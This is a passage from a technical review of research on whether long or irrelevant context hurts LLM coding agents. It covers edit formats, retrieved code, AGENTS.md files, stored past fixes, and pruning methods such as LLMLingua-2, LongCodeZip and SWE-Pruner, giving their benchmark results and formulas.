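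Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, found a similar gap after training a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each format. Averaged over five code-editing benchmarks, the model passed 57.1% of tasks when it rewrote the full code and 33.2% when it wrote unified diffs. Printing line numbers next to the input code raised the unified-diff pass rate only to 37.7%. The pass rate was 54.4% with diffs that located each change by the surrounding code instead of by line number. The engineers who built the repair agent described in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) also tried unified diffs and settled on search-and-replace.

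The two long-code benchmarks with published prompts both requested a patch file. In the SWE-bench experiments with 13,000 tokens of retrieved code, Claude 2 wrote 2,281 patches, of which only 988 could be applied. Of those, 302 worked only after a script had removed surplus lines and recalculated the headers. Rando and colleagues likewise requested a single patch for `git apply`. This may be why GPT-4.1 resolved about 1% of issues at every length while the older GPT-4o managed 11% at 32K. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on a patch format of its own, and Glukhov and colleagues found that it often used that format when the prompt didn't describe the standard one. (Rando and colleagues did include an example patch, and they suggest instead that newer models have become more specialised.)

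A different edit format would not have helped every model. GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, did far worse with search-and-replace than with unified diffs, so GPT-5-nano might have failed with either format. Rewriting whole files is not a solution when the files are large. When Jimenez and colleagues had Claude 2 rewrite whole files under oracle localisation, its resolve rate dropped from 4.8% to 2.2%.

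In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that format and prompting matter. They put nearly the whole repository into the prompt, removing comments and tests, and dropping the files that looked least relevant when the remaining code didn't fit. The model then had to restate the relevant code, reason step by step and write search-and-replace edits. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified when a selection step chose among eight patches, and 51% of a 100-issue sample without that step. An OpenHands agent using the same model had a reported score of 46.4%.

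The same model had resolved 7% of the LongCodeBench issues at a million tokens. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the issues differ and those in SWE-bench Verified are older and better known. But a gap this large suggests that the way LongCodeBench poses the task accounts for much of the low scores. LongCodeBench prompts models for only the patch, and when Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step from their own prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on their 100 issues dropped from 32% to 9%.

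Their other results do give weak support to the view that surplus text hurts. Leaving comments and docstrings in the code lengthened the average repository from about 1.4 million to 2 million tokens and lowered the resolve rate from 32% to 27%. The rate was 32% with the needed files at the front of the prompt, 28% with them in random positions, and 26% with them at the end. With 100 issues, differences of this size could be due to chance. The method's cost is a stronger argument against it, averaging $2.60 per issue, compared with $0.87 for the agent and $0.25 for Agentless.

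### Which code helps and which code harms

None of these experiments separates the amount of code from its content. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, varied the content. Their task was to write one function in an existing project from a description, and they tested three kinds of addition:

- file context, meaning everything above the target function in the same file
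- API information about the project's own functions that the correct solution calls
- similar code, meaning the five snippets in the repository that best matched the target

The table shows the percentage of functions that passed all their tests on the first attempt, on two benchmarks, RepoExec and CoderEval.

| Added to the description | GPT-4o mini, RepoExec | GPT-4o mini, CoderEval | Gemini 1.5 Flash, RepoExec | Gemini 1.5 Flash, CoderEval |
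|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Similar code | 16.9 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 13.5 |
| API information | 25.6 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 22.6 |
| File context | 29.0 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 23.0 |
| File context and similar code | 22.5 | 14.4 | 24.2 | 13.9 |
| File context and API information | 37.8 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 25.2 |
| All three | 29.9 | 19.6 | 32.7 | 22.2 |

Similar code did little by itself. It lowered accuracy in all four columns when added to file context, and again when added to a prompt that already had both useful kinds of context. The largest drop was 17 points, for GPT-4o mini on CoderEval. Gu and colleagues explain that a repository often contains no function that does the same job as the one being written, so the closest match is misleading.

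Length alone can't explain this pattern, because file context and API information also lengthened the prompt, and both helped. Their advantage is probably exaggerated, though, because the researchers took the list of API functions from the correct solution. That list gives away part of the answer, and a real search would find only some of the functions. The researchers also used the correct code to search for similar snippets, so a retriever without it would presumably find worse ones. Both models are small and from 2024, and stronger models may be better at ignoring a poor match.

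### Outdated code

Retrieved code can also be relevant but out of date. A search index may hold an older version of a project, with functions that have since gained or lost arguments. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 17 such changes from five Python libraries and had models complete a short piece of code that calls the changed function. The prompt contained the current definition, the definition from one commit earlier, both, or neither, and did not indicate which was current. The table counts the calls that matched each definition.

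| Code in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: obsolete / current | GPT-4.1-mini: obsolete / current |
|---|---|---|
| Current definition | 0 / 17 | 0 / 15 |
| Obsolete definition | 15 / 0 | 13 / 1 |
| No retrieved code | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The obsolete snippets clearly led both models to write obsolete calls. In 22 of the 28 cases, the model left out an argument that the current version requires. But the snippets hardly reduced the number of correct answers, because without any retrieved code each model got only 1 of 17 right. Instead, they changed the errors from calls that matched neither version to plausible calls that had been correct one commit earlier, which a developer might find harder to spot.

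Including both the current and the old definition prevented most of the damage. Obsolete calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1-mini, whichever definition came first. A compressor could therefore do more harm by dropping the current definition than by keeping an old one.

The test is small and deliberately difficult for the models. The prompt told them to rely on the retrieved code, and in earlier trials strong models had ignored misleading snippets when the task named the intended function. Weng and colleagues also checked the calls by matching text patterns rather than running the code. A coding agent normally reads files from the current version of a project, so it should encounter this problem less often. It can still create a similar problem by editing a function, because earlier observations of that function are then out of date but stay in the conversation unless the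 scaffold removes them.

### From a single reply to an agent

These results apply most directly to fixed pipelines such as Agentless, but some people also apply them to agents. For example, *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) cites the fall from 29% to 3% to argue that coding agents do worse as their context fills up. This argument has some basis, because each step of an agent's run is a single pass over a long prompt. If surplus code makes one reply worse, it could make any step worse.

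Unlike a model that must answer in one pass, an agent can often recover from its mistakes. If a search-and-replace edit fails, the agent sees the error and can try again. It can also run tests and reopen files. In mini-SWE-agent, a command generates the final diff from the edited files, so the model never has to count lines for a diff header. The code in an agent's prompt is also likely to be more relevant than random filler, because the agent chose to read it, and any distractors may be more convincing for the same reason.

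Raju and colleagues also ran GPT-5-nano as an agent on what appear to be the same 100 issues. It resolved 31%, compared with none when it had to answer in a single reply. They attribute agents' success to splitting a task into steps with short contexts, since full conversations generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Shorter prompts may well have helped, but the agent could also test its work and did not have to write a diff by hand. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these advantages.

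They also found that failed runs used more tokens than successful ones for GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-32B. This is weak evidence that a long context causes failure. The researchers point out that difficult issues may take more work and also be less likely to be resolved. Failure can also make a run longer, because a stuck agent will keep searching and testing. Determining whether long context causes failure would require experiments that change what the same agent reads on the same issues.

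## Added code, documentation and past solutions in agents that work step by step

In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added retrieved code to an agent's opening prompt and compared the results with runs on the same issues that started from the bug report alone. Other researchers have run similar experiments with project documentation and records of earlier fixes. In most of these experiments, the added text had little effect on how many issues the agents resolved, even when much of it was unnecessary. The clearest signs of harm come from short texts about the wrong problem.

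### An evidence package and a random-code control

For each issue, Yang and colleagues built an "evidence package" without using the reference fix. A search model ranked the repository's functions by how well they matched the issue text. The package included the top three functions in full, leaving out tests, and the locations of seven more. A second retriever, which follows links between definitions, then added related code, such as functions that the top three call and their neighbours in the same file. The package was at most 1,000 lines, or about 14,000 tokens. When the agent made its first edit, or at step 8 if it had made none, the scaffold replaced the package with a list of the locations it had shown.

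Some runs received only the three candidate functions (about 1,200 tokens), and others kept the package to the end. A third set received random code as long as the package. This control matters because it adds length without adding relevance, and most tests with real code lack it.

The main model was the open model Qwen3.6-27B. It worked in a minimal scaffold that allowed one shell command per step, with a limit of 50 steps and 64,000 tokens of context. In most runs the agent could read and edit the code but not run the project's tests, because the sandbox lacked the necessary libraries.

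### Less searching, about as many fixes

In this scaffold, the package reduced the Qwen models' reading and searching commands by 18–34%. The table shows the average change per run and the change in resolve rate.

| Runs | Reading and searching commands | Resolve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 SWE-bench issues outside Verified | −5.97 | −1.9 |
| 80 SWE-bench Verified issues | −6.64 | +3.8 |
| 219 new SWE-bench Verified issues | −4.87 | 0.0 (on 217) |
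| 183 Django and SymPy issues, mini-SWE-agent, tests available | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| 80 SWE-bench Verified issues, Gemma-4-26B | +0.46 | −2.6 (on 78) |

The results on the small sets could easily be chance. On the first 80 Verified issues, for example, the agent did better on 13 and worse on 10. The 217 new issues are the best evidence. Before these runs, Yang and colleagues decided to treat a change of less than five points in either direction as no effect, and the result's entire margin of error fell within that range.

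Adding random code hardly changed the number of reading and searching commands (+0.68 per run), so the package must have shortened the search because of its relevance, not its length. The control is also evidence against the idea that surplus text by itself sends an agent looking in the wrong places, or at least that it makes the agent search longer. It doesn't settle whether surplus text leads to worse patches, because Yang and colleagues give no resolve rate for the random code in their text.

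Most of the package was code the agent would not have chosen to read. On Loc-Bench, a benchmark about finding the code to change, agents running without the package never opened 80% of the code it would have shown. Including it did no measurable harm, but the agent saw it only briefly, because in a typical run the scaffold removed the package at step 6.

The runs that kept the package to the end were exposed to it for much longer, but their costs suggest that this did no harm on SWE-bench Verified either. Total cost rose by at least 80%, while cost per resolved issue rose by only 61%. If both figures cover the same runs, the agent must have resolved roughly 12% more issues than without the package. On the other 80 SWE-bench issues, the same calculation is consistent with either a modest gain or a modest loss.

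Yang and colleagues argue that finding the code faster didn't lead to more fixes because the package helps an agent find where to edit but not judge whether an edit is right. Giving the agent the true edit locations raised the resolve rate by only 5.8 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). They also examined 43 issues in which the function to be fixed relied on a second function that the issue named. When the agent already had the first function, adding the second made its patch no more likely to edit the right function than adding a random function of the same length.

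Evidence that points to the wrong place may do more damage. In one experiment, a smaller model explored the repository first and passed on one to five locations with a short note. In 57% of runs, the locations included a function that the true fix changed. On the 25 issues where they included no such function, the share of patches that edited the right function fell by 12 percentage points. This comparison was exploratory, and those issues may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the note.

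The package also made runs 36–42% more expensive in the main experiments with Qwen3.6-27B, even with cached input priced at a tenth of fresh input. Showing only the three candidate functions achieved a third to a half of the package's reduction in searching. Those runs cost between 12% less and 5% more than runs where nothing was shown.

### The next command and the finished answer

Counting commands doesn't show whether the agent chose them well. Yang and colleagues tested this more directly using 71 fixed states, each taken from a run without evidence, just after a first command that named none of the files the true fix changes. From each state, they had the model continue five times with nothing added and five times with each of three kinds of evidence. They then measured how often the next command named a correct file.

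| Added to the prompt | Next command named a correct file |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 |
| Locations of the three candidate functions | 0.74 |
| Code of the three candidate functions | 0.75 |
| Related code | 0.72 |

Here more context led to better actions. A short list of locations worked as well as the code itself, which suggests that the agent mainly needed the locations. But the probe provides little evidence about long prompts, because Yang and colleagues cut the related code to 6,000 characters, a small part of the full package, and did not include a random-code condition. They describe the probe as exploratory.

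A pilot with 40 Loc-Bench tasks appears to show the opposite. The agent worked in mini-SWE-agent and had to name the places in the code to change instead of writing a fix. It had 50 steps and ran once per task in each condition.

| Added to the prompt | First-ranked file correct | Runs that did not finish |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.750 | 2 |
| List of locations | 0.675 | 4 |
| Three candidate functions | 0.625 | 6 |
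| Full package | 0.600 | 7 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the evidence gets longer, as the impairment claim predicts. However, the drop from 0.750 to 0.600 is only six tasks, and five more runs failed to finish with the package than without it. On the 30 tasks where the agent finished in all four conditions, function-level accuracy was about the same. The evidence seems to have kept some runs from reaching an answer in time, without making the answers worse, though it is unclear why. When the agent had to write a fix in the minimal scaffold, the package instead raised the share of runs that submitted one by 14 points on each of the two sets of 80 issues.

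Retrieval was more useful after the agent had finished. On 184 other Loc-Bench tasks, Yang and colleagues appended the search model's ranking to the agent's short list of locations, which raised the score for having the right functions among the first ten from 0.386 to 0.538. Part of this gain came from filling places in the list that the agent had left empty.

These experiments have several limits:

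- All seven models in the study are open models, and five come from the Qwen family.
- Yang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could. A frontier model that reasons at length may make better use of evidence, or may be more easily drawn into following it up.
- The 50-step cap cut off many runs. In a repeat of the package experiment in mini-SWE-agent, more than half of the runs hit the cap with or without the package, and the reduction in searching was only 6%. (The 183-issue experiment allowed 250 steps and also found no gain in fixes.)
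- The scoring used the changes left in the project's files, which can differ from the patch the agent submitted, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

### Context files such as AGENTS.md

Many projects now keep a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with notes for coding agents on the project's structure, tools and conventions. The scaffold loads this file at the start of a run, so the agent reads it whether or not it is relevant to the task. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested these files on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of the tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 288 evaluated runs.

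| Documentation | Claude Code, passed | Codex, passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Context file always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages the agent could open | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because most tasks were so easy that an agent always passed or so hard that it never did. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

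Khatri also looked at patches that failed only a few tests and found no missing fact that a context file could have supplied. In one case the agent built a whole compiler optimisation but introduced an error in it. In another it refreshed a login token after a failed request, when the tests required refreshing it beforehand. Khatri then reran two such tasks with and without documentation, and the context file never turned a failure into a consistent pass. On one of them, Claude Code passed two of three runs with no documentation, one with the context file and none with the wiki. Three runs per condition are too few to show that the documentation did harm.

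Two earlier studies seem to disagree about whether context files are useful. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, ran Codex on 124 small code changes from ten repositories. With an AGENTS.md file present, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and median output fell by 17%. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from less popular repositories. They found that model-generated context files raised costs by 20–23% on average, and developer-written ones by about 19%.

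The studies don't conflict on correctness, because only Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the changes worked. Lulla and colleagues just checked by hand that 50 of them looked like real attempts. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). The news site The Decoder reported a gain of about 4 points from developers' files, which is higher than the paper's current figure.

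The remaining disagreement is about effort, and the choice of agent is unlikely to be the main reason for it. Khatri suggests that each study may have drawn tasks on which its own agent happened to be sensitive to context, and describes the work of Gloaguen and colleagues as a study of Claude agents. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used. With developers' files, Codex's average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, though with wide margins of error.

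The content of the files is a more plausible explanation, because agents tend to follow the instructions in them. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched and read more files when they had a context file. Removing the section on testing from generated context files cut GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks from $0.47 to $0.37 without a significant change in its success rate.

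Instructions can also save work. In one of Khatri's repositories, the compiler opshin, the context file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. In another repository, which had no such warning, runs with context took 82 seconds longer. Lulla and colleagues' tasks were also small, with at most 100 changed lines, so the agent may have had fewer chances to carry out extra instructions.

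Context files are a poor test of whether long prompts do harm, because they add little length. The developer-written files that Gloaguen and colleagues used averaged 641 words, while prompts can reach tens of thousands of tokens, and file length had no clear relation to success. The files are a better test of whether unneeded instructions do harm. GPT-5.2 used 14–22% more reasoning tokens with generated files, which Gloaguen and colleagues take as a sign that the instructions made the tasks harder. Any added difficulty was too small to clearly affect the success rate.

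Another of their experiments helps explain why the files made so little difference. When they removed all other documentation from the repositories, generated files raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average. Normally an agent can look up most of what the file contains, so the file saves it little work and a poor overview does little harm. Wrong instructions are probably more dangerous, because agents follow these files closely. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can follow outdated instructions over the code itself.

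### Records of earlier fixes

A past solution to a related issue could save an agent a lot of work, or lead it to copy a fix that doesn't apply. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of issues linked by cross-references on GitHub. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first attempted a set of base issues, and the researchers stored every trajectory, including failed ones. The agent then worked on the related issues. The most detailed comparison used 300 stored attempts and 99 related issues, with one run per issue in each condition.

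| Past work available to the agent | Issues resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26.3% |
| All full trajectories, agent chooses | 26 | 26.3% |
| The related trajectory only | 27 | 27.3% |
| All summaries, agent chooses | 22 | 22.2% |
| The related summary only | 34 | 34.3% |

Each summary was simply the closing summary from a trajectory. Summaries averaged 217 tokens, compared with 25,634 for full trajectories.

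Two of the conditions gave the agent the same related attempt, one as a full trajectory and the other as a summary, so they come close to a direct test of condensing. The agent resolved seven more issues with the summary. Its shorter length may have helped, and so may its content. Zhu and colleagues point out that trajectories contain false starts and wrong assumptions that the agent only corrected later, and a closing summary leaves most of these out. Runs with the summary cost more, averaging $0.85, compared with $0.77 with the full trajectory and $0.79 with neither.

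When the agent had to choose a past attempt itself, it found the related one for only 18% of issues when searching full trajectories and 36% when searching summaries. It resolved as many issues with the trajectories as with no past attempts, although the first trajectory it retrieved averaged about 137,000 tokens. With the summaries, which were around 370 tokens each, it resolved four fewer. If length were the main danger, the trajectories should have done more harm than the summaries. A confidently worded summary of the wrong fix may mislead the agent more than a long log that it can skim or abandon. But with only 99 issues, a difference of four could well be due to chance.

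The gain from the right summary was smaller in a larger test. Zhu and colleagues gave five agents the related summary for each of 376 issues, and all five improved, by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. GPT-5.3 Codex, the strongest of them, rose from 22.6% to 23.9%.

Even these gains may overstate what past solutions can do in practice. By the researchers' counts, at least 113 of the 376 related issues were fixed by the same pull request as their base issue. For those issues, a good summary of the earlier attempt may have described the answer. In ordinary work, an agent would rarely have a solution that close, and would have to find any that existed. With three ready-made memory tools, which search stored attempts and return short extracts, the agent resolved between 24% and 30% of the 99 issues. Two of the tools beat both kinds of search by the agent itself, but none matched the hand-picked summary.

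### Code that agents open and code that they use

Agents also collect a lot of surplus code by themselves. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measures how much of the code they collect is needed, using 1,136 issues from 66 repositories. Experienced developers started from the true fix for each issue, traced the code it depends on, and marked the parts needed to write it. To check that the marked code was sufficient, the researchers gave GPT-5 only that code and five attempts to write a passing patch. If all five failed, other annotators marked the code for that issue again.

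During each run, the benchmark records every piece of code the agent opens. Before submitting a patch, the agent also has to declare which code it considers essential. If *S* is all the code it opened, *D* the code it declared and *G* the code the developers marked, then the loss between opening code and using it is

$$\text{usage drop} = 1 - \frac{|D \cap G|}{|S \cap G|}$$

A drop of 0.4 means that the agent omitted from its declaration 40% of the needed code it had opened. The table shows results for four models in mini-SWE-agent.

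| Model | Usage drop | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.179 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.431 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.435 | 40.2% |

The two models that lost more of the needed code also resolved fewer issues. This is only weak evidence that agents lose track of important code among everything else they have read, because the declaration is the agent's own account and a model may use a function without listing it. The four models also differ in many other ways. Devstral 2's runs were unusual in that it often wrote out a whole solution with imagined command outputs, possibly because it had seen benchmark issues in training.

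In one of the benchmark's case studies, an agent had the right information but did not act on it. In Django issue 11138, the software ignores a time-zone setting for several kinds of database. An OpenHands agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code. It saw the SQLite and Oracle directories in a file listing and reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it fixed only the MySQL code. The first search result seems to have led it to focus on MySQL, although nothing in the case suggests that it had too much text to read.

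The benchmark's comparison of scaffolds gives a clearer view of surplus code because all of them used GPT-5. Precision is the share of lines in the agent's final context that the developers had marked as needed, and recall is the share of all marked lines that the context contained.

| Scaffold | Precision | Recall | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 0.318 | 0.461 | 45.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.301 | 0.606 | 47.2% |
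| SWE-agent | 0.228 | 0.476 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.203 | 0.472 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.195 | 0.584 | 51.2% |

The scaffolds with more surplus code in their contexts resolved as many issues as the others, or more. If irrelevant code were a major cause of failure, they would be expected to resolve fewer. However, five scaffolds are too few to establish a pattern, they differ in much besides what they retrieve, and gaps of two points on 500 issues could be due to chance. Among the four models, those with higher recall resolved more issues, but those with higher precision did not. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved the most issues, with the highest recall and the lowest precision.

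### What these results mean for the impairment claim

These studies offer little support for the broad claim that any surplus text makes an agent work less well. Agents given thousands of tokens of code they would not otherwise have read resolved about as many issues as they did without it, probably in part because they could open other files. Still, none of the studies reports how many issues an agent resolves with a large amount of plainly irrelevant code in its prompt, so a moderate effect remains possible, especially in runs much longer than 50 steps.

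The narrower claim that text about the wrong problem misleads agents is more plausible. It fits the scout's missed locations and the badly chosen summaries, as well as the earlier one-pass results with similar and outdated code. The samples are small, but their results all agree. If this claim is right, what a compressor keeps matters more than how short it makes the prompt.

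## Pruning retrieved code by token, function or line

Pruning means deleting parts of a text and leaving the rest unchanged. Pruning methods differ in whether they delete tokens, lines or whole functions, and in how much information about the task they use. Deleting tokens allows very fine cuts but can leave code that no longer parses. Deleting whole functions keeps the remaining functions intact, but those may still contain a lot of unneeded code.

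### Deleting tokens with LLMLingua-2

In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to choose which words of a prompt to keep without seeing the question or task. They had GPT-4 shorten meeting transcripts by removing unimportant words, with instructions not to change, reorder or add any. Comparing each transcript with its short version gave every word a keep or discard label, and the small model learned to predict those labels. To cut a new prompt to a third of its length, the method keeps the third of the words with the highest predicted probability of a keep label, in their original order.

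This works fairly well for meetings, because speech contains many words that a reader doesn't need. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 86.9% of questions about meetings correctly from prompts a third of the original length, compared with 87.8% from the original prompts. The training labels were not perfect. In one published example, GPT-4 cut a 43-word passage to 17 words, and the short version still mentions three resolutions but lists only two.

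Code has fewer words to spare. Take this function:

```python
def get_user(user_id, cache=None):
    if cache is not None and user_id in cache:
        return cache[user_id]
    return load_user(user_id)
```

A token pruner might reduce it to something like this (an invented example):

```
get_user user_id cache
    if cache None user_id cache
        return cache user_id
    load_user user_id
```

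Python can't parse the result. Without "is not", a reader can't tell whether the condition requires the cache to be present or absent. An agent that edits by search-and-replace also has to quote the existing lines exactly, which it can't do from the pruned version.

When Wang and colleagues tested SWE-Pruner, 98.5% of their code samples parsed correctly before pruning, but only 0.29% did after pruning with LLMLingua-2. The effect on performance varied by task. On multiple-choice questions about code, their model did about as well with LLMLingua-2's output as with the full code. On code completion, where the model has to write the next piece of a program, exact matches fell from 40.5% to 15.5%, only slightly above the 13.5% it managed with no context. On the code tasks of LongBench, a long-context benchmark, Pan and colleagues had seen GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rise from 54.2 to 62.8 with a third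 of the prompt. That gain evidently doesn't carry over to every model and benchmark.

### Ranking functions by perplexity with LongCodeZip

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeZip*, delete whole functions first and then parts of the functions that remain. Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For an instruction *q* of *N* tokens that follows some code *c*, it is

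$$\mathrm{PPL}(q \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(q_i \mid q_{<i}, c)\right)$$

where $P(q_i \mid q_{<i}, c)$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the code and the earlier tokens.

Suppose an instruction has three tokens, and without any code the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If putting a certain function in front of the instruction raises all three probabilities to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2. LongCodeZip scores each function by this reduction,

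$$\mathrm{AMI}(c,q) = \mathrm{PPL}(q) - \mathrm{PPL}(q \mid c)$$

so this function scores 2, and one that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores 0.

The score is meant to find relevant code that shares few words with the task. Shi and colleagues give the example of a `train_model` function that needs settings from a class called `Config`. A search for similar text may miss the class, but a model should predict the training code better when the class is in its context.

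LongCodeZip keeps the highest-scoring functions that fit a token budget and replaces the others with placeholders. It then divides each remaining function into blocks, starting a new block wherever a line's perplexity jumps well above that of its neighbours. More relevant functions may keep a larger share of their tokens. Within each function, it picks the set of blocks with the highest total relevance that fits. For example, with room for 100 tokens, it would pick two 50-token blocks with relevance scores of 0.6 and 0.5 over one 60-token block with a score of 0.9.

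In their own tests, Shi and colleagues found that pruning with LongCodeZip caused little or no loss. On 500 Python completion tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced an exact match in 32.4% of cases with about a quarter of the context, compared with 31.8% with all of it. GPT-4o fell from 40.8% to 38.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.2% to 40.2%. In RepoQA, a model must find and reproduce a function from its description. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved from 38.3% to 75.3% on this test, while GPT-4o and Claude changed by about a point, so long context seems to have been a much bigger problem for the weaker model. RepoQA favours LongCodeZip over token pruners, because the answer must closely match the original function and the researchers set LongCodeZip to keep functions whole. LLMLingua-2, a token pruner, reduced Qwen2.5-Coder's RepoQA score from 86.0% to 2.8%.

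Choosing the right functions mattered most. Ranking functions by text similarity instead of perplexity lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's exact-match rate on the completion tasks from 32.4% to 25.2%, while leaving out the block stage lowered it by only 1.2 points. A compressor with 0.5 billion parameters worked nearly as well as one with 7 billion, so the compressor can be much smaller than the model that writes the code.

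LongCodeZip did worse in the later SWE-Pruner study, where it lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's exact matches from 40.5% to 28.0% even though it removed less of the code. Yuling Shi was a lead author of both studies, so the second team is very unlikely to have misunderstood the method. With full context, the model scored 31.8% in the LongCodeZip study and 40.5% in the SWE-Pruner study, so the set-ups clearly differed.

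### SWE-Pruner: a question with every read

LongCodeZip ranks code against a single instruction, but an agent's needs change during a run. It may first look for the class that handles a feature and later check who calls one of its methods. SWE-Pruner lets the agent state its current need each time it reads code:

1. The agent issues a reading command such as `cat` or `grep` and may attach a question, for example "How is authentication handled?" The question has to be a complete sentence without file names or line numbers, because the pruner sees only the command's output. If the agent attaches no question, it gets the full output.
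2. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the question and the output together and gives every token a relevance score.
3. The program averages the scores of the tokens in each line.
4. It returns the lines whose average is above 0.5.

If $T_j$ is the set of tokens in line *j* and $s_t$ the score of token *t*, the score of the line is

$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t \in T_j} s_t$$

Suppose the agent asks, "Where does the code reject an expired session?" The table gives invented scores for six lines of code. Only words count as tokens.

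| Line | Token scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import time` | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.30 | removed |
| `def check(token):` | 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.60 | kept |
| `    log.debug("checking token")` | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.30 | removed |
| `    if token.expires < time.time():` | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | kept |
| `        raise SessionExpired(token)` | 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.70 | kept |
| `    return token.user` | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.40 | removed |

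The word "token" scores 0.6 in the logging line, but the line's average score is too low to keep it. The three remaining lines answer the question and still parse. However, the agent no longer sees that the file imports `time` or that the function returns a user, and it may need both facts to edit the code.

### Training the scoring model

Wang and colleagues started with 200,000 pieces of code from public GitHub repositories. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote questions about them covering nine kinds of work, such as debugging, refactoring and adding a feature. It then answered each question from the code alone and cited the lines it had used, along with enough of the surrounding structure to make sense of them. These cited lines were labelled as the ones to keep. A second large model judged the results and accepted about one in six, which left 61,184 labelled samples. The labels are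 therefore based on what one model cited when answering questions, and nobody tested whether the cited lines were enough to fix a bug.

If the scoring model judged every token separately, it might keep scattered fragments. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it with a conditional random field, which scores a whole sequence of keep and remove labels at once. Leaving out two small terms for the first and last tokens, the score of a sequence *y* is

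$$S(y) = \sum_{t} e_{t,y_t} + \sum_{t>1} a_{y_{t-1},y_t}$$

where $e_{t,y_t}$ measures how well a label fits token *t*, and $a_{y_{t-1},y_t}$ how well it fits the label before it. The training loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct sequence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log \sum_{y'} e^{S(y')} - S(y)$$

The sum covers every possible sequence $y'$.

Suppose that keeping three neighbouring tokens is worth 2, −0.5 and 2, removing any of them is worth 0, and each pair of neighbours with the same label adds 1. Judged separately, the middle token would go. But keeping only the outer two scores 4, while keeping all three scores 3.5 + 2 = 5.5, so the model prefers to keep the whole run. Because a line's last token is next to the following line's first token, the same term links neighbouring lines. (Wang and colleagues also use this layer to choose labels when pruning,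 without explaining how its choice combines with the 0.5 threshold.)

### SWE-Pruner on SWE-bench Verified

The main test ran mini-SWE-agent on all 500 issues. A round is one command and its output, and the last two columns are averages per issue.

| Model | Pruning | Issues resolved | Rounds | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 353 | 51.0 | 911,000 | $0.504 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Pruner | 360 | 41.7 | 701,000 | $0.369 |
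| GLM-4.6 | None | 277 | 49.3 | 791,000 | $0.055 |
| GLM-4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 283 | 36.6 | 488,000 | $0.035 |

Token use fell by 23% for Claude and 38% for GLM, and the number of rounds fell by 18% and 26%, respectively. (The study's introduction reports a 39% token saving for Claude, which doesn't match its results table.) The gains of seven and six issues are small enough that they could be due to chance.

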